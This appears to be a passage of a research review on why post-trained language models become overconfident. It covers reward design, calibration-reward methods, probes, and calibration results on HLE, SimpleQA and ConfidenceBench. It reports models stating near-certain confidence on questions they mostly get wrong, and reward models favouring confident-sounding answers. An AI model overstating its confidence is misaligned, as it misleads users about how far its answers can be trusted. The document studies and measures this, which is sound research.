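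A distorted scale would look like this, with most of the useful range squeezed into the last few points below 100%. A correction can spread those points out again. On a four-option question, for example, a temperature of 2.5 turns 95%, 99% and 99.9% into 63%, 76% and 89%. The chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested also fit this reading, since their letter probabilities were badly calibrated but often separated right answers from wrong ones well.

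Information about whether an answer is correct also remains in the network's internal activations after post-training. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a Mistral model after ten rounds of DPO. The probes separated near-certain right answers from near-certain wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 in the middle and late layers. The score for the model labeled as the base was similar, but it is hard to interpret because the probes reportedly used 2,000 near-certain errors and the pretrained Mistral model made fewer than 100.

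The probes may succeed partly by recognising difficult questions. Near-certain errors were more common on PopQA than on TriviaQA, so a probe could do better than chance just by detecting an obscure name, without any information about the particular answer. That would still be useful for calibration, because a model that can detect obscure names could use this information to lower its confidence on them, even if its output doesn't yet reflect it.

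Two other studies recovered calibration after post-training. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers it from a post-trained model's internal activations, using the matching pretrained model as a guide instead of labeled answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 for a Qwen3 4B model that was given supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence that the information needed for calibration survived post-training, because the extra fine-tuning could have supplied it.

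Most of this evidence suggests that post-training distorts the confidence scale rather than removing information, at least for questions in general. The evidence is less clear for hard questions, because the tests of discrimination mix them with easy ones. A model can get a respectable AUROC on a mixture by being less confident on obscure topics, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within those topics. Researchers would need to measure AUROC within each difficulty level, before and after post-training, to tell which explanation holds for hard questions. If AUROC stayed the same on those questions while ECE rose, a separate correction for them would be enough to restore calibration. If AUROC fell towards 0.5, users would need a source of confidence other than the model's output.

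## Training experiments: which objectives cause overconfidence and which reduce it

Controlled training runs suggest that the reward used in reinforcement learning is a main cause of overconfidence after post-training. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise log loss, which rises steeply when a model is confident and wrong. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only right answers, so a wrong answer gets the same reward however confident the model is. Adding a penalty for miscalibrated confidence generally lowers calibration error by more points on hard questions than on easy ones. Hard questions still have much larger calibration error afterwards, especially questions about obscure facts. All the training experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

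### Three ways to score a hard question

Suppose a model's favourite answer to a certain kind of question is right 20% of the time. With $c$ as its confidence in that answer and $y$ as the outcome (1 or 0), training could score the model in three ways:

$$\text{log loss}=-y\ln c-(1-y)\ln(1-c)$$

$$R_{\text{right-or-wrong}}=y,\qquad R_{\text{Brier}}=y-(c-y)^2$$

The table gives the average of each score over many such questions. A good model has a low log loss and a high reward.

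| Confidence | Log loss | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 95% | 2.41 | 0.20 | −0.52 |
| 99% | 3.69 | 0.20 | −0.58 |

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a reward based only on whether the answer is right gives it no reason to state 20% confidence rather than 99%, because the reward is the same at every confidence level. Expected log loss and the expected Brier penalty are both lowest when the model states 20%, and expected log loss grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%.

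That penalty matters mostly on hard questions. If the model states confidence $c$ and its true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward with the Brier penalty is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. Compared with stating $p$, stating 95% confidence therefore lowers that average by 0.56 when the model is right 20% of the time, but by only 0.0025 when it is right 90% of the time.

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, but it pushes token probability and sampled confidence up. For example, a model might face a group of hard questions that it can't tell apart, where the right answer is A for 40% of them, B for 35% and C for 25%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the three answers those same probabilities, which is perfect calibration. But answering in those proportions earns an average reward of only 0.345, while always answering A earns 0.40. Reinforcement learning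 therefore pushes the model towards answering A every time, which would make it 60 points overconfident. On an easy group, where A is right for 98% of the questions, always answering A would make it only 2 points overconfident.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests also give models a reason to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that when a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, "I don't know" is never the best response. On the 20% question, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The incentive matters most on hard questions, because a cautious model would answer easy ones anyway. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks surveyed in the paper use this scoring, including GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*.

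The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which means } p>t$$

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), so a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average.

The paper also traces some errors to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration doesn't prevent these errors, but it should keep the model's confidence in them low. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes hallucinations to both next-word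 prediction and tests that count only accuracy.

This is an argument about incentives, not a training experiment. It explains why developers who select models by test scores would end up with models that guess, but not why those models would also report high confidence. A model could answer every question and still report 20% confidence in its guesses.

### Reinforcement learning and rising confidence

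Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that the reward models used in RLHF gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. They tested two fixes on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both reduced calibration error. One trained the reward model on responses that included confidence scores, and the other adjusted each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. If the bonus for high confidence is the same on every question, it does the most harm on questions the model usually gets wrong.

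Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has no reward model to mislead, but confidence still rises. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes a response more likely in future. If two of ten responses are right, each right one gets an $A_i$ of +2. If eight of ten are right, each right one gets +0.5. A right answer to the harder question therefore gets four times the reinforcement, even if it was a lucky guess.

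In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Confidence rose about twice as much as this error, probably because accuracy also improved.

The evidence is limited, because the test has only 30 problems and there was no easy set for comparison. The confidence measure is also unclear. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but over a long solution that product would be far below 0.88, so the figures are probably per-token averages.

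They also offer a proof that a right-or-wrong reward makes a model put all its probability on one response. That conclusion is too strong, because a model earns the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one right response or spreads it over several.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, but it gives a better test of difficulty because it measured stated confidence on 16 datasets. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.5% and ECE fell from 13.3 to 8.4 points. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, accuracy stayed at about 21% and ECE rose from 64.1 to 72.0 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, training left its mean confidence at about 98% on MATH-500 but raised it from 85% to 93% on PopQA, where accuracy had not improved.

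The same runs are evidence that post-training distorts the confidence scale rather than removing the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell only from 0.749 to 0.728 on PopQA and stayed at 0.61 on MinervaMath, a hard mathematics set, so most of that information survived within both hard datasets. However, the starting model had already been through post-training, which could have removed information earlier.

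### Different objectives, same training data

*Know When You're Wrong* compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO by training copies of the chat version of Qwen3 4B on the same data for 1,600 steps each. On mathematics and trivia, it measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The averages cover seven tasks.

| Training | Average ECE | Average AUROC | GSM8K ECE | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA accuracy |
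|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.069 | 0.255 | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.052 | 0.191 | 54.4% |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 53.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced overconfidence by far the most, and it helped most on TriviaQA, where the model was least accurate. Accuracy there fell slightly, so the improvement must have come from a change in the model's confidence.

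The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. The paper attributes the lower ECEs to higher accuracy. That can't explain the drops on TriviaQA, where GRPO cut ECE by 0.064 and DPO by 0.083 while accuracy hardly changed.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about causes. Qwen3 4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tested what happens after calibration has been damaged, not how the damage begins. The training data also included examples of the self-evaluation task with the correct "Yes" or "No" for each answer, so the fine-tuned model had practised judging its own answers on the same seven tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses may help much less, and in the Tülu 3 checkpoints it made near-certain answers less reliable.

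The starting model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. On TriviaQA, only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 82% after supervised fine-tuning. A system can look up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the starting model, raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, so users had little control over how cautious the system was.

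*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a 32-billion-parameter model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and another learned from right-or-wrong rewards (GRPO). The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them (on-policy distillation). Confidence was measured by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Because this isn't a probability of being right, the study measured how well confidence ranked problems and solutions, not ECE.

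Of the three methods, GRPO gave the worst signal, before any reasoning, of which problems the model would solve. Its AUROC was 0.46 and 0.38 on the two hard AIME sets, and even lower on the easier AMC 2023 (0.18) and MATH-500 (0.26). An AUROC far below 0.5 still carries information, because the ranking can be reversed. On MATH-500, this would give 0.74, about the same as the best method.

GRPO gave the best confidence signal after reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident tenth and took a vote among their answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a vote among all the solutions.

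| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −4.6 | +6.7 | −8.0 |
| AIME 2025 | −2.0 | +11.4 | −2.7 |
| AMC 2023 | −13.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |
| MATH-500 | −2.2 | +3.5 | −3.2 |

GRPO's gains were largest on the two hardest sets, so the confidence of the finished solutions was informative there. But each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of 6.7 points is only two problems. The losses in the other columns are also ambiguous, because discarding nine-tenths of the votes can lower accuracy even when confidence is informative.

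### Calibration rewards

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Brier-penalised reward from the scoring example. They found that this method, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty on stated confidence, a model that states its true chance $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average, so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected score. This would not hold if log loss replaced the Brier penalty. A model with a 10% chance of being right would score $0.10-0.33=-0.23$ on average, even if it stated 10% confidence. It would score higher, at zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong with 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids that problem, but it gives only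 a weak incentive to attempt very hard questions. When the model has a 20% chance of being right, attempting the question scores only 0.04 points more on average than giving an answer certain to be wrong.

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. Models tend to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so reinforcing right answers also raises confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. In their proof, they treat accuracy as fixed when calculating the calibration goal. In practice, rising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two goals conflict only if confidence rises faster than accuracy.

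Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), trains accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The accuracy reward affects only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward affects only the confidence. The calibration target also uses the share of correct answers in the group of samples, which is less noisy than a single outcome. Across five mathematics tests, Qwen3 8B trained this way matched GRPO's accuracy and was 4.3% more accurate than with RLCR. Its ECE was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training.

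*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested RLCR and DCPO on the same model and did not find the accuracy advantage. Across eight mathematics sets, accuracy was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with a plain right-or-wrong reward. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR on MATH-500 (6.5 points against 7.5), but a higher one on the harder MinervaMath (29.1 against 23.1) and PopQA (50.0 against 47.9).

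### Why hard questions stay overconfident

After RLCR training, Qwen3 8B's confidence still changed too little with difficulty. From MATH-500 to MinervaMath, its accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7. Its mean confidence was about 75% on both MinervaMath and NQOpen, a set of factual questions, although it answered 52% of the MinervaMath questions correctly and only 23% of the NQOpen questions. It was overconfident by 23.0 points on MinervaMath and by 52.4 on NQOpen.

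*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* attributes this to the narrow range of figures that models state before reinforcement learning begins. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it rarely gets the chance to reward low confidence. If the model states the confidence figure $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and that figure earns $u_i$ on average, then the gradient for its score $\eta_i$ inside the network is

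$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all the figures. On the 20% question, suppose the model states 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 20% in the other. The gradient towards 20% is then about 0.006. If it stated each figure half the time, the gradient would be 0.14, or 25 times as large. In a group of eight samples, the chance that even one states 20% is only 8%.

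The remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate $q$ and the response's own outcome:

$$c^{*}=0.5\,q+0.5\,y$$

On the question the model answers correctly 20% of the time, right responses get a confidence target of 60% and wrong ones get 10%, so the average target across all responses is 20%. The fine-tuning set contains equal numbers of responses at each target level, so the model trains on the whole range. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

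The table gives ECE in percentage points for Qwen3 8B, with the datasets in order of the starting model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Starting accuracy | Starting ECE | ECE after RLCR | ECE after CalibSFT and RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 3.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| MATH-500 | 84.5% | 13.3 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| TriviaQA | 55.2% | 36.9 | 23.3 | 10.7 |
| MinervaMath | 47.5% | 47.7 | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 52.8 | 23.1 | 14.3 |
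| WebQuestions | 21.9% | 71.8 | 56.1 | 36.3 |
| PopQA | 20.9% | 64.1 | 47.9 | 32.2 |

The two stages together reduced calibration error most on hard questions, by 36 points on MinervaMath and 32 on PopQA, compared with only 9 on MATH-500. Higher accuracy can't explain the PopQA result, because accuracy stayed at 21%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on PopQA fell from about 85% to 53%.

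That is still far above 21%, and discrimination barely improved. AUROC on PopQA rose from 0.749 to 0.766, so the model had mostly become less confident about everything in the set. AUROC rose more on MinervaMath, from 0.61 to 0.73, probably because all the training questions were mathematical.

CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 combinations of five calibration methods and 16 datasets, but it sometimes worsened calibration on easy questions. Used alone, it raised ECE on GSM8K from 3.4 to 30.6 points because the model became severely underconfident, and RLCR then corrected this. When DCPO was used instead of RLCR, adding CalibSFT raised ECE from 2.3 to 13.6 points on DROP, a reading test where accuracy was above 80%.

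The narrow range of starting confidence may not be the only reason that RLCR fell short. The training runs for RLCR and DCPO discarded every group of eight responses that were all right or all wrong. A question that the model gets right 2% of the time produces an all-wrong group 85% of the time, so the filter removed most of the training data from the hardest questions, which would be the most useful for teaching low confidence. The filter can't be the whole explanation, since another method in the comparison, C3RL, kept all the groups and was worse calibrated than RLCR. Running RLCR without the filter would show how much it matters.

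### Probes trained only on easy questions

Most of these fixes need training questions that the model gets wrong, and such questions become scarce as models improve. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews tried to do without them. They estimate confidence with probes of the model's internal activations. A probe trained on easy questions gets almost no examples of errors, so it tends to predict success on every question.

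To solve this, the researchers temporarily weaken the model, either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of its attention layers, or with unlearning, which trains it to do worse on easy science questions. The weakened model makes mistakes on easy questions, and the researchers train a probe to recognize its activations when it does. They then apply the probe to the original model. This doesn't change the original model's answers, so its accuracy stays the same.

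The table gives the ECE of probes that read the activations after the answer, first with ordinary training and then with dropout.

| Model | GPQA (hard) | MMLU-Pro (hard) | ARC-Easy (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 → 0.179 | 0.455 → 0.100 | 0.054 → 0.199 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.610 → 0.533 | 0.406 → 0.274 | 0.027 → 0.014 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.399 → 0.237 | 0.261 → 0.086 | 0.008 → 0.181 |

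Dropout lowered ECE on both hard sets for all three models, but raised it on the easy set for two of them. Unlearning helped less on most of the hard tests and did less harm on the easy set. Neither method reliably improved AUROC. Hager and colleagues compare the effect to a correction applied after training, which changes the level of confidence more than the ranking of answers by confidence.

Confidence estimates on GPQA could still be much improved. Llama's best probe had a Brier score of 0.227, where lower is better. Giving every answer a confidence of 24.7%, the model's accuracy on that test, would have scored 0.186. The probe is still useful because nobody would know that accuracy in advance, but it provided little information about individual questions.

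### Larger models

The causes probably apply to larger models too. The scoring example and the argument about guessing don't depend on the number of parameters, and post-training also worsened the calibration of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B. *Know When You're Wrong* found the same sharpened confidence in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as in the 4-billion one. Average ECE was 0.116 for the larger model (79% of its error rate) and 0.163 for the smaller (75%), so the larger model's lower ECE is what would be expected from its higher accuracy alone.

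The evidence on methods that reduce overconfidence covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters. CalibSFT also worked on Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model than Qwen3 8B, where it cut the ECE remaining after RLCR from 30.3 to 12.7 points on MinervaMath and from 7.8 to 5.3 on MATH-500. These two models, which come from different families, can't establish a trend with size, and neither can the three that Hager and colleagues used.

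Larger models seem to state confidence in the narrow, high range that CalibSFT is meant to widen. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, stated nearly 90% confidence on law school logic questions that it mostly got wrong. But a larger model also solves more of any given training set, so it has fewer errors to learn low confidence from. Even for Qwen3 8B, 61% of the CalibSFT targets were exactly 0 or 1 before balancing, because the model solved many questions on every attempt or on none. To use the same method on a much stronger model, developers would need harder questions with reliable answers, which are expensive to write. GPQA, which has a few hundred such questions, cost about $120,000 to build.

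## Released models on questions near the limit of their ability

On *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a test of expert-level questions, the most accurate released models have much lower calibration errors than the least accurate ones. Higher accuracy would produce most of that difference even if confidence stayed the same. A few models are clearly less confident than others of equal accuracy, so overconfidence on such questions isn't inevitable.

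Released models are poor evidence about how size affects calibration, because companies rarely disclose a model's size, and they change the training data and post-training at the same time as the size. But released models are the only evidence about the most capable systems.

### How HLE measures confidence

One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the 2,500 questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The model being tested writes out its reasoning, answer and confidence, and a second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference.

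The calibration error is a root-mean-square error. The program sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into bins of equal size and compares each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. HLE uses the program's default of 100 answers per bin, so chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an error of at most about 5 points. *AssertBench* (2025) uses bins of 50 and *TCSAlgBench* uses bins of 40, so their estimates are noisier.

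The HLE leaderboard lists accuracy $a$ and calibration error, but not mean confidence $\bar c$. The two figures still limit what mean confidence can be:

$$a+\mathrm{RMSCE}^2\;\le\;\bar c\;\le\;a+\mathrm{RMSCE}$$

The upper limit always holds, because the RMS error is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The lower limit holds if the model is overconfident in every bin, because each gap is then between 0 and 1, and its square can't be larger than the gap. For GPT-4o, with 2.7% accuracy and an error of 89 points, mean confidence was between 82% and 92%.

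### Calibration error from early 2025 to late 2026

The early 2025 figures in the table come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the HLE paper. The later figures come from the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues run with Scale AI. A model that was certain of every answer would have a calibration error about equal to its share of wrong answers.

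| Model | Listed by | Right | Wrong | Calibration error | Possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | 97.3% | 89 | 82–92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 4.1% | 95.9% | 84 | 75–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Early 2025 | 4.6% | 95.4% | 88 | 82–93% |
| o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 83 | 77–91% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | August 2025 | 7.8% | 92.2% | 75 | 64–83% |
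| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6% | 78.4% | 72 | 73–94% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | 74.7% | 50 | 50–75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4% | 75.6% | 67 | 69–91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 68.4% | 49 | 56–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 65.6% | 46 | 56–80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 63.8% | 47 | 58–83% |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 59.4% | 50 | 66–91% |
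| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 55.7% | 38 | 59–82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 53.6% | 51 | 72–97% |
| Second place | Autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 53.5% | 20 | 51–67% |
| First place | Autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 45.2% | 39 | 70–94% |

In Google's models, higher accuracy accounts for the whole improvement in calibration error. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 42 points and calibration error fell by 37. The newer model's calibration error is 51, close to the 54 it would have if it gave every answer with 100% confidence.

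OpenAI's models became less confident between GPT-4o and GPT-5, provided that GPT-4o was overconfident throughout. Accuracy rose by 23 points while calibration error fell by 39, and the two models' possible ranges of mean confidence don't overlap. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 19 points but calibration error fell by only 12, so confidence may have risen again.

The same pattern appears across the 53 models that had a published calibration error in autumn 2026:

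| Accuracy | Models | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 | 78.9 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 85.7 |

From the lowest group to the highest, accuracy rises by 35 points and calibration error falls by 35, so their sum stays about the same. That sum is only an upper limit on mean confidence, which may still have changed. In the highest group, mean confidence could be anywhere from about 62% to 86%. But there is no sign in these figures that the strongest models are generally more cautious.

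Two models with almost identical accuracy can have very different calibration errors. The model in second place was right 46.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 46.4% of the time and had an error of 51 points. Phan and colleagues had already listed a model with an error of 34 points at 20% accuracy in August 2025. Over the following year, the highest accuracy more than doubled, but only one model achieved an error below 34 points.

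Phan and colleagues' results on HLE's text-only questions allow a rough comparison by size, because they include three open reasoning models with similar accuracy and published parameter counts. The model gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, had a calibration error of 76 points and an accuracy of 15.5%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had an error of 78 points and an accuracy of 15.4%, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, had an error of 78 points and an accuracy of 14.0%. Calibration did not improve across this more than fivefold range in size, but the three models also come from different developers.

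The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 has the same number of parameters as the original but went through further post-training. Its accuracy on text-only questions was higher, at 14.0% compared with 8.5%, but its calibration error was also higher, at 78 points compared with 73. If confidence had stayed the same, the gain in accuracy should have reduced the error, so the newer version was probably more confident.

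### Questions chosen because earlier models failed

Humanity's Last Exam tested every proposed question on several leading models first. A question went to expert review only if the models failed it or, on multiple choice, did no better on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this check.

About four in five attempts therefore failed to produce a question that the models got wrong. Some of these were revisions of the same question, and an attempt failed if even one of several models answered correctly. Still, high confidence may have been much more reasonable on all the proposed questions than it looks on the ones that survived. The filter models' scores are the least informative on the leaderboard because those models had already failed the questions once. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*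 attributes their few right answers to random variation between runs.

The selection artefact should be weaker for later models, although they still share some errors with the filter models. Part of the fall in calibration error since early 2025 may therefore come from newer models sharing fewer of those errors.

Publishing the questions could have the opposite effect. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after HLE separately because their developers had access to the questions. A model that had memorised some answers would have higher accuracy and a lower calibration error on HLE, but would be no better calibrated on new questions of the same difficulty.

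Faulty reference answers also make models look more overconfident than they are. If a fifth of the references were wrong, a perfectly calibrated model that was right half the time would score 40% and look 10 points overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the HLE team partly replicated the finding. Those two subjects make up 18% of the test, so these faults would affect about 5% of all questions, far too few to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50 points, though other subjects may also contain mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects faulty questions and scores eight models on both versions, which separates errors in the test from errors in the models' confidence.

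In its description of HLE, Scale AI treats high calibration error together with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects with the example of a model that is always right but reports 0% confidence. Such a model never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%. The example is extreme, but the published figures don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an error of 38 points could include some underconfidence.

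The newest models may make HLE less useful as a test of confidence on hard questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 80.2% accuracy on HLE-Diamond, an official refined set of 1,000 questions launched in September 2026. At that accuracy, a model that was certain of every answer would have a calibration error of only about 20 points, equal to the best figure on the main leaderboard. Scale Labs ranks models on HLE-Diamond by accuracy and lists no calibration error.

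### SimpleQA

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, so it tests obscure knowledge better than HLE does. Wei and colleagues measured stated and sampled confidence in four OpenAI models. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy in all four, although answers with higher stated confidence were right more often. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

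The larger models were also far more accurate. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%, so GPT-4o's overconfidence would have been about 30 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's even if both models had stated the same confidence. Chhikara's results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions could have a similar explanation.

Wei and colleagues measured sampled confidence by asking each question 100 times and comparing how often an answer appeared with how often it was right. The two rose together in every model and roughly matched in o1-preview. But o1-preview, which had been through extensive post-training, overstated its confidence when asked for a percentage. On hard factual questions, its repeated answers therefore gave information about its errors that its stated percentages did not. Nakkiran and colleagues found good sampled calibration on SimpleQA in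 pretrained models, so this kind of calibration can survive at least some forms of post-training.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) released *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. They removed duplicates and faulty reference answers and balanced the topics. Their main score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions a model attempts. It gives some credit for declining to answer but doesn't measure calibration.

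### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller test that avoids two of HLE's problems, because its questions are private and nobody chose them because models had failed them. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, recall of a particular word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" facts. The team ran 15 models three times each and used the Brier score to grade the models' stated confidence.

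The larger model had the lower (better) Brier score in every generation compared, but it was also more accurate every time, and the Brier score rewards accuracy. To adjust for this, the fourth column of the table gives $a(1-a)$, the score that a model with the same accuracy $a$ would get by stating $a$ as its confidence in every answer. If a model's actual score is well below that, its confidence helps to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

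| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |
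| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |

After this adjustment, the larger model kept its advantage in both Claude generations and in Gemini 3.1, but not in GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 improved on constant confidence by 0.062, Mini by 0.070 and Nano by 0.075, but the differences between them are small enough to be noise. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a higher ECE than their smaller counterparts. In this test, larger models consistently had better Brier scores, but they were not always better calibrated.

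GPT-5's Brier score varied with reasoning effort. It was 0.141 on low, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high. On low effort, GPT-5 did worse than both of the smaller models in its family.

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score of the 15, behind both models of the previous generation. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to its accuracy. However, it was Google's lightest model in the test, so it isn't a direct successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models in the same product line improved with each release. Opus's score fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, and Sonnet's from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145.

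Strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, such as one asking the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. The human volunteer was right on 28% of these questions, close to chance.

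This is encouraging because the models lowered their confidence on questions they couldn't answer. But these questions are unusually easy to recognise as unanswerable, and the prompt defined 25 as a random guess. A proof with a subtle mistake has no such cue. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench, yet its calibration error on HLE was 46 points. If that error were all underconfidence, its mean confidence could not have exceeded 34%, which is hard to reconcile with the overconfidence that HLE reported in other models.

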